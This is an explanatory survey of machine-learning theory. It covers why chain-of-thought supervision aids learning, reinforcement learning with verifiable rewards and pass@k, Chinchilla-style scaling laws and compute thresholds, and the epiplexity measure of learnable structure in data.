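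The same proof covers every function in P if the training data contains the output of every gate in a circuit that computes it. This includes decryption functions, which no efficient learner can learn from inputs and answers alone if the cipher is secure. They can be learned from worked steps because the steps reveal the key, just as the first labels in the parity task reveal which bits belong together. In both cases, the learner doesn't have to search for the secret because whoever wrote the steps already knew it.

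Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, showed how gradient descent finds the pairs in a one-layer transformer. Training uses teacher forcing, meaning that the model sees the correct earlier steps in place of its own. Attention starts out uniform. The gradient for each step then contains averages of the form

average of (label of this step) × x_a × x_b,

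one for each pair of earlier values a and b. This average is exactly 1 for the right pair and close to 0 for all others. A single large update therefore moves attention to the right pair at every step simultaneously. For d input bits, slightly more than d² examples are enough, leaving out constants.

Without teacher forcing, mistakes in early steps disrupt the training of later ones. Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blanks out a level of the tree until the level below it works. With some further changes to the model, training takes log₂ k updates for k secret bits, or five for k = 32. In their experiments with 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples, a model trained only on answers did no better than chance. A model trained on its own chains without the filter improved on some steps but never learned to predict the answer. Models trained with either teacher forcing or the filter solved the task.

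### Chain length and the number of examples

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a longer chain need not require more data if the model applies the same rule at every step, as a language model does. This holds even though a longer chain gives the model more chances to go wrong.

For a finite class of rules, the bound from the first section explains why. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules for writing the next token. Running a rule for T steps gives one function from prompts to answers, so there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions, whatever T is. With ε and δ at 0.01, about 70,000 examples are enough, even if they contain only prompts and answers. If each of 10,000 steps could follow a different rule, the bound would rise to about 690 million examples.

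For an infinite class with VC dimension d, the number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to d·T if they omit the chain, but only as d·log T if they include it. With the chain, the growth is slower because m worked solutions contain mT individual decisions, which the class can label in at most about (mT)^d ways. At T = 10,000, the factor multiplying d is about 9 instead of 10,000. This bound holds even when every token of the chain must be correct. According to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), later work removed the explicit dependence on T but introduced a larger factor that depends on the class.

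Training on the chain saves computation as well as data. The learner only has to find a rule that predicts each next token, which is ordinary supervised learning. If it is trained on answers alone, it has to find a rule whose unseen intermediate outputs lead to the right answers. When the rule is a threshold unit, standard methods solve the first problem easily, but the second can be as hard as breaking a cipher.

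### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure of which tasks need worked steps, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that carry appreciable information about the answer, given how often each token occurs in the whole input. For the parity of a few hidden bits, it is the number of those bits. They conjecture that ordinary training from random weights can't get started efficiently when the globality degree grows with the input, but they have proofs only under extra assumptions.

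In the main example, the input lists 2n connections between points, in random order. The connections form either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n points, and the question is whether two given points are connected. Any small selection of connections looks almost the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least about n. A transformer with about log n layers can represent a solution, but in the experiments the training needed rose steeply as the rings grew.

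Abbe, Bengio and colleagues showed that giving the model room to write does not remove the barrier if training does not supervise the intermediate text, a setup they call an agnostic scratchpad. Supervising the steps can remove it. If the model learns to write out the path from one of the two points, each step only requires looking up the next connection. But a model that learns such steps may still fail on problems longer than those in its training data, for example because it has tied each step to a position in the text.

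An inductive scratchpad addresses this by giving every step the same form. Two special tokens divide the text into states, and the model computes each new state from only the question and the previous state. It therefore learns one rule that it can repeat for short or long problems. On some arithmetic tasks, models trained this way handled inputs up to six times longer than any in training, depending on how the researchers formatted the numbers.

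Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found a theoretical reason why the format matters. They studied an idealised learner that sees correct chains up to some length and must continue correctly at much greater lengths. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, it can do this reliably only for problems in TC0, so it loses the extra power of a chain. The obstacles are copying arbitrary text and finding the latest of several values assigned to the same variable.

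The remedy gives each memory location its own signpost token and records each change as "from old value to new value". The model can work out the current value by counting changes instead of finding the last one. With as many signposts as the problem needs, the idealised learner can simulate any Turing machine at lengths it has not seen. In experiments, signposts and recorded changes improved accuracy on longer problems but did not make it perfect. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* reaches a similar guarantee by changing the position encodings, so the limit applies to the usual design, not to all transformers.

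### Learning from a final reward

Worked solutions are often unavailable for training, but a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no successful attempt to reinforce.

A model that produces a correct chain with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to get one. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, all of which must be right. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, then p = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, and the first success takes about 8 attempts on average. At 50% per step, p is 1 in 1,048,576, so it takes about a million. With a checker that could confirm each step separately, the model would instead need about 40 attempts at single steps,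 two for each step.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) turned this into a general theory in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their central quantity, coverage, is the ratio of a good response's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the pretrained one. If the ideal model always writes one particular response and the pretrained model writes it with probability p, coverage is 1/p. They proved that coverage is a lower bound on the running time of any algorithm that can access the pretrained model only by sampling from it. A learner with unlimited computation can need fewer rewards than this, because it can choose very informative responses to test, so this is another computational-statistical gap.

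They also gave an algorithm for a simple class of models. It needs few rewards and runs efficiently when coverage is good. Under stronger assumptions, a learner that explores token by token can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. In the example, that corresponds to 40 attempts instead of a million.

Training on easier problems first can also raise p. At 50% per step, a ten-step problem takes about 1,000 attempts. If practice on such problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the 20-step problems then take about 8 attempts. Revealing part of a known solution has a similar effect. Given the first 15 of 20 steps, a model at 50% per step needs only about 32 attempts to find the rest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model trained with standard RLVR learns nothing from problems just beyond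 its reach, and proposes a curriculum to get past them.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Researchers look for new abilities using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up and overtook them at large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already had all the reasoning paths of the trained models.

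An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with some loss of this kind. According to the paper, others hold that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model even at large k.

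Averages can hide gains as well as losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. An appreciable fraction became solvable during ordinary RLVR, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. These gains were increasingly offset by losses on other problems, which the paper attributes to training too long on problems the model could already solve. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model gains and loses, and finds that most of the benefit of its own training method comes from not losing problems the base model solves only rarely.

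Evidence from inside the models favours sharpening, at least for arithmetic. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but not its internal representations of reasoning errors. The model could still solve new problems, because it can combine old operations more reliably without changing how it represents errors in them.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts still fails 256 attempts in a row about 77% of the time, so some "newly solvable" problems were probably just rare successes before. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in the AIME competition, random guessing gives a pass@256 of about 23%. Comparisons at large k therefore need to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

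Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a base model would eventually produce any solution given enough attempts. Whether a solution was "already there" therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. If a model must get 20 steps right and has a 50% chance at each, its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is about 0.02%. If training on shorter problems raises the chance at each step to 90%, pass@256 rises to nearly 100%. By the pass@256 test, this training has added an ability, although it did so entirely by sharpening, which made the model more reliable at steps it already got right half the time.

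## Scaling laws: predicting loss from a training budget

Theorists can derive exact rates for parities and single-index models because they choose the target function. Nobody can write down the target function behind web text, so engineers measure how the loss falls and fit a curve to it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. It is an empirical regularity, though several theories offer reasons for it.

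### The formula and the best split

The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the average logarithmic loss per token. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens.

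Training takes about C ≈ 6ND operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition during the forward pass, and computing the gradient costs about twice as much as that. If C is fixed, a model with 1% more parameters has to make do with 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the second term by α% of its value and raises the third by β% of its value. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

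αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

The constants in the original fit imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but two other methods in the same paper pointed to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to a fitting program that had stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from a published figure and obtained

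L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

which agrees with the other two methods.

DeepMind used 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The corrected law puts the optimum for this budget at 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had tested their result by training Chinchilla on the same budget, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. For this budget, the predicted loss is 0.157 above E at the optimum and 0.176 above E with 280 billion parameters. The optimal split reaches the higher of these losses with 53% of the computation.

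Because α and β are nearly equal, N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of C. With ten times the budget, the best choice is about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens, which cuts the reducible loss (the part above E) by about a third. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had used an earlier scaling law to recommend 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for the same increase. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

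*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to grow model size and training data together holds up. The exact formula is less certain, because it assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on model size. *Skaling* (2026) uses a formula without this assumption. On one large collection of runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when extrapolating to bigger models and less than half when extrapolating to more data, but the two formulas were about equally accurate for the most distant extrapolations.

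Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget excludes the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now deliberately train small models far beyond this ratio to make them cheap to run. Under the corrected law, a model with 36 billion parameters can match the 72-billion-parameter model if it trains on about 3.3 trillion tokens, or 93 per parameter. Its training takes 26% more compute, but it then needs half as much compute to process each token. The saving offsets the extra training compute after the model has processed about two trillion tokens.

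### Power laws from a power-law spectrum

A power law in the error can come from a power law in the data. The simplest case is linear regression with squared error. Suppose the input consists of uncorrelated directions, and the k-th has variance k^(−b) for some b > 1. Suppose also that a model that ignores direction k adds k^(−a) to its error, with a > 1. A model that learns only the first N directions then has an error of

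Σ_{k>N} k^(−a) ≈ N^(−(a−1)) / (a−1).

With a = 1.3, learning 100 directions leaves 21% of the initial error and learning 10,000 leaves 5%. The error keeps falling slowly because a long tail of small directions always remains.

Limited training time produces a second power law. After t steps, gradient descent has shrunk the mistake in direction k by a factor of about exp(−k^(−b)·t), leaving out the step size. It has therefore learned roughly the directions up to t^(1/b), and the rest contribute an error of about t^(−(a−1)/b). Ignoring constants, the total is

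N^(−(a−1)) + t^(−(a−1)/b),

which has the same form as the fitted law without E.

In a random-feature model, the N features are random combinations of the input, chosen without regard to which directions matter, and training adjusts only the weights on them. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan solved this model in 2024 and found that the loss has different exponents for model size and training time, as in the simple calculation. The two loss terms balance when the number of steps t grows as N^b. Each step takes computation proportional to N, so the best N for a compute budget C grows as C^(1/(1+b)). For b = 1.5, the number of steps should grow faster than the number of parameters, as C^0.6 compared with C^0.4.

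This balance does not always hold. In 2024 Paquette and colleagues analysed a similar model that sees a fresh example at every step, and found four main regimes for the best split. In some of them, the noise of single-example updates or the distortion from random features outweighs the errors included in the simple calculation. Over a large part of the range, parameters and steps should then both grow as the square root of C, whatever the exact spectrum. This is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues measured, but one matching exponent in a linear model is weak evidence that language models behave this way for the same reason.

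Real networks also change their features during training, in effect enlarging the directions that matter for the task. In a follow-up, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan found that this improves the exponent only on hard tasks, meaning those where a fixed-feature model's error falls more slowly than 1/t. If that error falls as t^(−r), feature learning changes it to t^(−2r/(1+r)). With a = 1.3 and b = 1.5, r is 0.2 and the new exponent is 1/3, so a tenfold cut in this error takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100,000 times as many. Because the error now falls faster with training time, the best split of compute shifts towards larger models, with N growing as about C^0.53 instead of C^0.4.

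### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues proposed a different account in 2023, in which a network learns many discrete skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and learns the most frequently needed ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)). A model with only the n most common skills fails wherever it needs one of the others, and by the same tail sum as before, their total frequency is about n^(−s).

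If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the reducible loss falls as N^(−s). If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, D tokens are enough to learn the skills whose frequency exceeds some constant divided by D. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−s/(1+s)).

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues combined many sparse parities into a single task. Extra input bits indicated which parity applied, and some parities came up much more often than others, following a power law. The network learned each parity suddenly, but the average loss across all parities fell smoothly. Later work proved this account for the parity task and some regression problems, according to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026).

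The simplest version of the account fits language models less well, because it implies that the data exponent is smaller than the size exponent. With s = 0.348, the data exponent should be 0.258, but the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Perhaps skills differ in how many parameters or examples they require. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments in which the loss followed a power law even though the data, such as random walks on graphs, had no explicit power law. A smooth curve is therefore consistent with several mechanisms.

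### Exponents from the statistics of text

None of these models gives a number for actual text. Cagnetta and colleagues derive one from two measurable quantities. The first is the correlation between tokens n places apart, which weakens roughly as n^(−κ). An estimate of this correlation from D tokens has a sampling error of about 1/√D, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about

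n* = D^(1/(2κ)).

The second quantity is the uncertainty about the next token when the n previous tokens are known. It falls towards its final value as n^(−γ). If a model makes good use of all the context within n* and none beyond it, its reducible loss is about (n*)^(−γ), which equals

D^(−γ/(2κ)).

More data thus lowers the loss mainly by letting the model use context from further back.

The researchers measured both exponents on TinyStories, a set of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

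| Text | γ | κ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Training on ten times more TinyStories text should let a model use context 3.7 times longer and cut its reducible loss by about 35%. The researchers then trained transformers on datasets of different sizes and fitted exponents to the measured losses. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped the predicted ranges for up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and for all 8 points on the WikiText curve.

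A more demanding test used a separate loss curve for each context length n. Rescaling the data by n^(2κ) and the loss by n^(−γ) made the curves fall almost on top of one another, as the theory requires.

The prediction has no adjustable parameters, but it depends on trained models because the uncertainty given n tokens is too hard to compute from raw counts. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of their largest training runs. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, and nobody knows whether the same mechanism operates with trillions of training tokens. The exponent also may not be a limit for every architecture. On artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, learned from less data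 than the theory would suggest.

### When data runs out before compute

Hoffmann and colleagues worked with more text than their models could use, so every training token was new. A developer with plenty of computation but little text has to train on the same data several times. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to find out what repeated tokens are worth. They replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data,

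D′ = U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is about 15.4. Four passes over the data are worth about 3.7 times the distinct tokens, almost as much as new text. Forty passes are worth only about 15 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times as much.

Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go on a fixed dataset with unlimited computation. With the usual settings, making more passes over the data and adding parameters eventually led to overfitting. They prevented this with stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every weight towards zero during training. The best strength was about 30 times the usual value. The loss then fell steadily with model size towards a limit, which they estimated by fitting a power law.

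Averaging the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, lowered this limit further. Models trained from different random starting weights make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. On 200 million tokens, the full recipe of repetition, regularisation, larger models and ensembles matched the estimated limit of a standard recipe with about five times as much data. A single model one-eighth the size of the ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit when trained to imitate its outputs. The dataset was about 7,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so the prediction that the gain persists at larger scales is a long extrapolation. Still, these results show that a data exponent fitted to one training recipe is not a limit on what a model can learn from the data.

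### Abilities that loss does not predict

Loss is an average over all tokens, so rare abilities barely affect it. If a skill matters for one token in a million and mastering it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average falls by 0.000003, which is too small for any fitted curve to show. Abilities that depend on later training are even harder to predict, because the scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

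Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, the exponential of the loss, as a shared measure of progress for safety standards. Pachocki (2026) made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also published OpenAI's loss trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the trend barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Kaplan's statement included figures comparing the loss with an index of general capability, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

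| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, score higher. Loss is still informative, since GPT-4.5 scores well above GPT-4o. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, although developers might behave differently under a cap.

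### Better algorithms shift the curve

A scaling law holds for one way of training. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation to reach any given loss, the whole curve shifts to the left, and switching to that method lowers loss as much as a tenfold increase in budget would. The old law can't be used to predict when such a method will arrive or how much it will help.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about 170 times Chinchilla's budget. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this operation count includes reinforcement learning. Compute still matters a great deal for training and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

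Some algorithms also change the slope of the curve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Such a method would look almost worthless in small experiments. If the saving grew steadily between those two scales, the reducible loss would fall as C^(−0.20) instead of the C^(−0.18) that the corrected Chinchilla law implies for optimally split budgets.

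Laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate face the same difficulty. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss some highly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

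## Epiplexity: how much structure a limited learner can extract from data

A scaling law predicts how well a trained model will predict text, but not how much the model has to learn to do so. Classical information theory doesn't measure this either, and pseudorandom numbers show why. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a one-gigabyte file (8 billion bits). An observer with unlimited computing power could find the seed by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, then describe the whole file with just the generator's code and the seed. To an observer with realistic computing power, the file looks like 8 billion random bits.

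### What the classical measures leave out

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits the best possible code needs to encode a draw from a distribution. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The generator's file has an entropy of at most 256 bits and a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code. Both definitions ignore the time needed to find or use the short description.

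They also count noise as information. A gigabyte of real coin flips scores about as high as possible on both measures, but a model trained on it learns nothing useful. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a short program, so self-play produces very little information by either measure. Yet the trained network contains megabytes of knowledge about how to play well.

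### The best description within a time limit

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure that separates structure from noise and depends on the available computation. It uses a two-part code, in which the first part describes a model and the second uses that model to encode the data. If a model P gives a dataset x the probability P(x), the second part takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. A more detailed model lengthens the first part but can shorten the second.

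The time limit T applies to the model. P must be a program that can compute the probability of any possible dataset, and generate random ones, within T steps. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the possible datasets X. The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T, the amount of structure. The average length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy H_T, the amount of noise.

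For n uniformly random bits, a program of constant length c can give every string the probability 2^(−n), so the total description length is at most n + c. The part that encodes the data can't be shorter than the Shannon entropy, n. That leaves at most c bits for the program's length, which is the epiplexity, so almost all of the description length is noise.

Suppose the string is either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability. A short program assigns each version a probability of 1/2, and the second part needs one bit to identify which version occurred. The structure and the noise are therefore both tiny, however long the string is.

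If a fast program P could compress a pseudorandom generator's n-bit output, it would also provide a test that accepts a string when P encodes it in at most n − t bits. Each accepted string has probability at least 2^(−(n−t)) under P, and probabilities sum to one, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass. A truly random string therefore passes with probability at most 2^(−t). By definition, no fast test distinguishes the generator's output from random bits by more than a tiny margin ε, so that output passes with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε. Summing these bounds from t = 1 to n limits the average number of bits P can save, and Finzi and colleagues conclude that H_T is at least n − 2 − nε. The epiplexity is then at most a constant plus nε.

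A fast observer thus finds about 8 billion bits of noise in the gigabyte file and almost no structure. If the observer had enough time to try every seed, H_T would fall to about 256 bits, while S_T would stay near the length of the generator's code. The theorem covers all polynomial-time observers but assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved.

Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues proved that some distributions over n-bit strings have an epiplexity of order log n or more. For a trillion-bit string, this lower bound is only about 40 bits, ignoring constants, so the theory does not yet account for the large amounts of structure that experiments suggest.

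The time limit also applies only to running the program, not to finding it. In sparse parity with 100 input bits and 10 secret positions, 44 bits identify the secret set. Given enough examples, the best two-part code for the labels stores those 44 bits in a program that runs quickly. The bits count as epiplexity even if some labels are wrong, in which case no known fast algorithm can find the set. Strictly, then, S_T measures the structure that a fast program can contain, which may be more than a fast learner can discover. Estimates from training runs avoid this problem because they include the computation spent on training.

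### Older measures of structure

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is a precedent for part of the definition. It is the length of the model part in a nearly shortest two-part description of a string, with no time limit. Adding a time limit makes it useless, because a short interpreter that runs any program and stops at the limit can then serve as the model for every string, and all the structure moves into the data part. Epiplexity avoids this by requiring the model to compute probabilities within the limit.

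Logical depth is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string, so it measures computation rather than the amount of structure. A 2020 theory of usable information comes closer to epiplexity. It defines V-entropy as the lowest average loss that a restricted family of models can reach. V-entropy resembles H_T, but the theory has no counterpart to S_T. Epiplexity is therefore new mainly in measuring the size of the model under a time limit.

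### Estimating structure from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use transformers trained by gradient descent. To measure what a network has learned, they estimate how many bits it takes to describe the training process that produces its weights. Counting the bits in the weights themselves would give too high a figure, because 100 million parameters at 32 bits each take up 3.2 billion bits even before training.

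The simpler estimate, based on prequential coding, is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over 100 million tokens, then stays at 3 for another 900 million. The area is ½ × 2 × 100 million, or 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) of structure. Encoding a billion fresh tokens with the finished model takes another 3 billion bits, which count as noise. Random and trivial data both have low estimates, because the loss stays flat on random data and drops almost immediately on trivial data.

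This method can greatly overestimate how much a model has learned when learning is slow. For a parity of 4 secret positions among 30, 15 bits are enough to identify the secret set. But if the loss stays near one bit per label for 10,000 batches of 32 examples and then drops to zero, the estimate is about 320,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a heuristic, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which need not give an upper bound on the difference.

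The more rigorous estimate of epiplexity uses requential coding, in which a student network learns from a teacher network that is slightly ahead of it. The student generates candidate training examples using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. The code records only which candidates to accept so that the accepted examples follow the teacher's distribution. This takes few bits when the two networks make similar predictions, because the number of bits is roughly the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Anyone with the code can replay the student's training, so the code's length is a valid description length for the student.

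Requential estimates are more rigorous but typically take 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the simpler estimates, which are usually several times larger but tend to rank datasets similarly. In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues applied the rigorous method to several datasets of 5 billion tokens each. Random and repetitive strings had little structure, images had much more, and text had the most. The requential record can only grow during training, so it includes information that the student later forgets.

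With either method, the researchers look for the model size and training length that give the shortest total description within a compute budget. The result still depends on that budget, the architecture and how well they tuned the training. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), who want to measure how much structure a system learns per joule of energy, call such figures "benchmark-relative rather than universal" in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*.

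### How computation creates structure

The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that processing a dataset cannot add information about the source it came from. The theorem assumes an observer with unlimited computation, who could redo the processing themselves. It therefore does not show that synthetic data is worthless to a learner with limited computation, even though a program generates that data from existing data or rules.

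Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule determines a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Transformers were given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The estimates are for 100 million tokens of final rows.

| Rule | Behaviour | Structure (S_T) | Noise (H_T) |
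|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Low | High |
| 54 | Complex patterns that move and collide | High | Medium |

The three programs have the same length and running time, but only rule 54 produced much structure that the transformers could learn. Finzi and colleagues also proved that a transformation can add only a little total information (structure plus noise) if a short, fast program can reverse it. Useful synthetic data should therefore come from processes that are hard to reverse, though rule 30 shows that being hard to reverse is not enough.

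A learner may need a longer program than the one that generated the data. In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells. Hiding cells barely lengthens the generating program, but the model has to infer them from the outcome. The estimated epiplexity grew with each hidden cell, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, gives a similar example from mathematics. A short program can list every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts by trying all possible strings. A learner without time for that would do better with a longer program that contains reusable mathematical ideas.

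More computation can also lower epiplexity. When a transformer directly predicted the final row of rule 54 after 64 steps, epiplexity rose with the compute budget. Above a certain budget, the best model instead wrote out 16 successive states, much like a chain of thought. This let it apply the simple rule repeatedly, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly notes that the epiplexity of simulated markets can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

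Training first on structure created by a program can help a network learn real text. Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates abstract symbols, keeping the versions that best prepared a small transformer for a given task. After the same fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, networks first trained on the best programs' output reached a per-byte perplexity of 5.28, compared with 5.60 for networks that started from random weights. Pretraining on data from previously published generators raised perplexity to 5.69, so synthetic pretraining can also do harm.

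### Why the order of data matters

The total Shannon entropy of x and y is the same whichever one a learner predicts first, but their time-bounded entropy can depend on the order. One example uses a one-way permutation f, which rearranges the n-bit strings in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If a random x comes first, it takes n bits, and f(x) then adds almost none. If f(x) comes first, it also takes n bits, but a fast program has only a negligible chance of recovering x from it. Finzi and colleagues proved that, if such permutations exist, the time-bounded entropy is higher when f(x) comes first, by a margin that exceeds any constant multiple of log n for large enough n.

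To look for a similar effect in structure, they trained transformers with 1 to 160 million parameters on chess games. One format gave the moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the position first. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder. At larger budgets, the position-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. At small budgets the difference disappeared, probably because both models had learned only surface statistics.

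The researchers then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models were about equally accurate on chess puzzles, but the position-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This fits the idea that more structure transfers better, but the data formats could also explain the result. The judging task starts with a position, as did the position-first training data, while the other model's training data had positions only at the end of a game.

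### Does more structure mean better transfer?

Training on text has helped models with tasks as different as robot control and theorem proving, while training on images has not helped as broadly. Finzi and colleagues suggest this is because text contains more learnable structure. They estimated the epiplexity of text, chess games and small images, using 5 billion tokens of each and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the highest estimate, followed by chess and then images. Over 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

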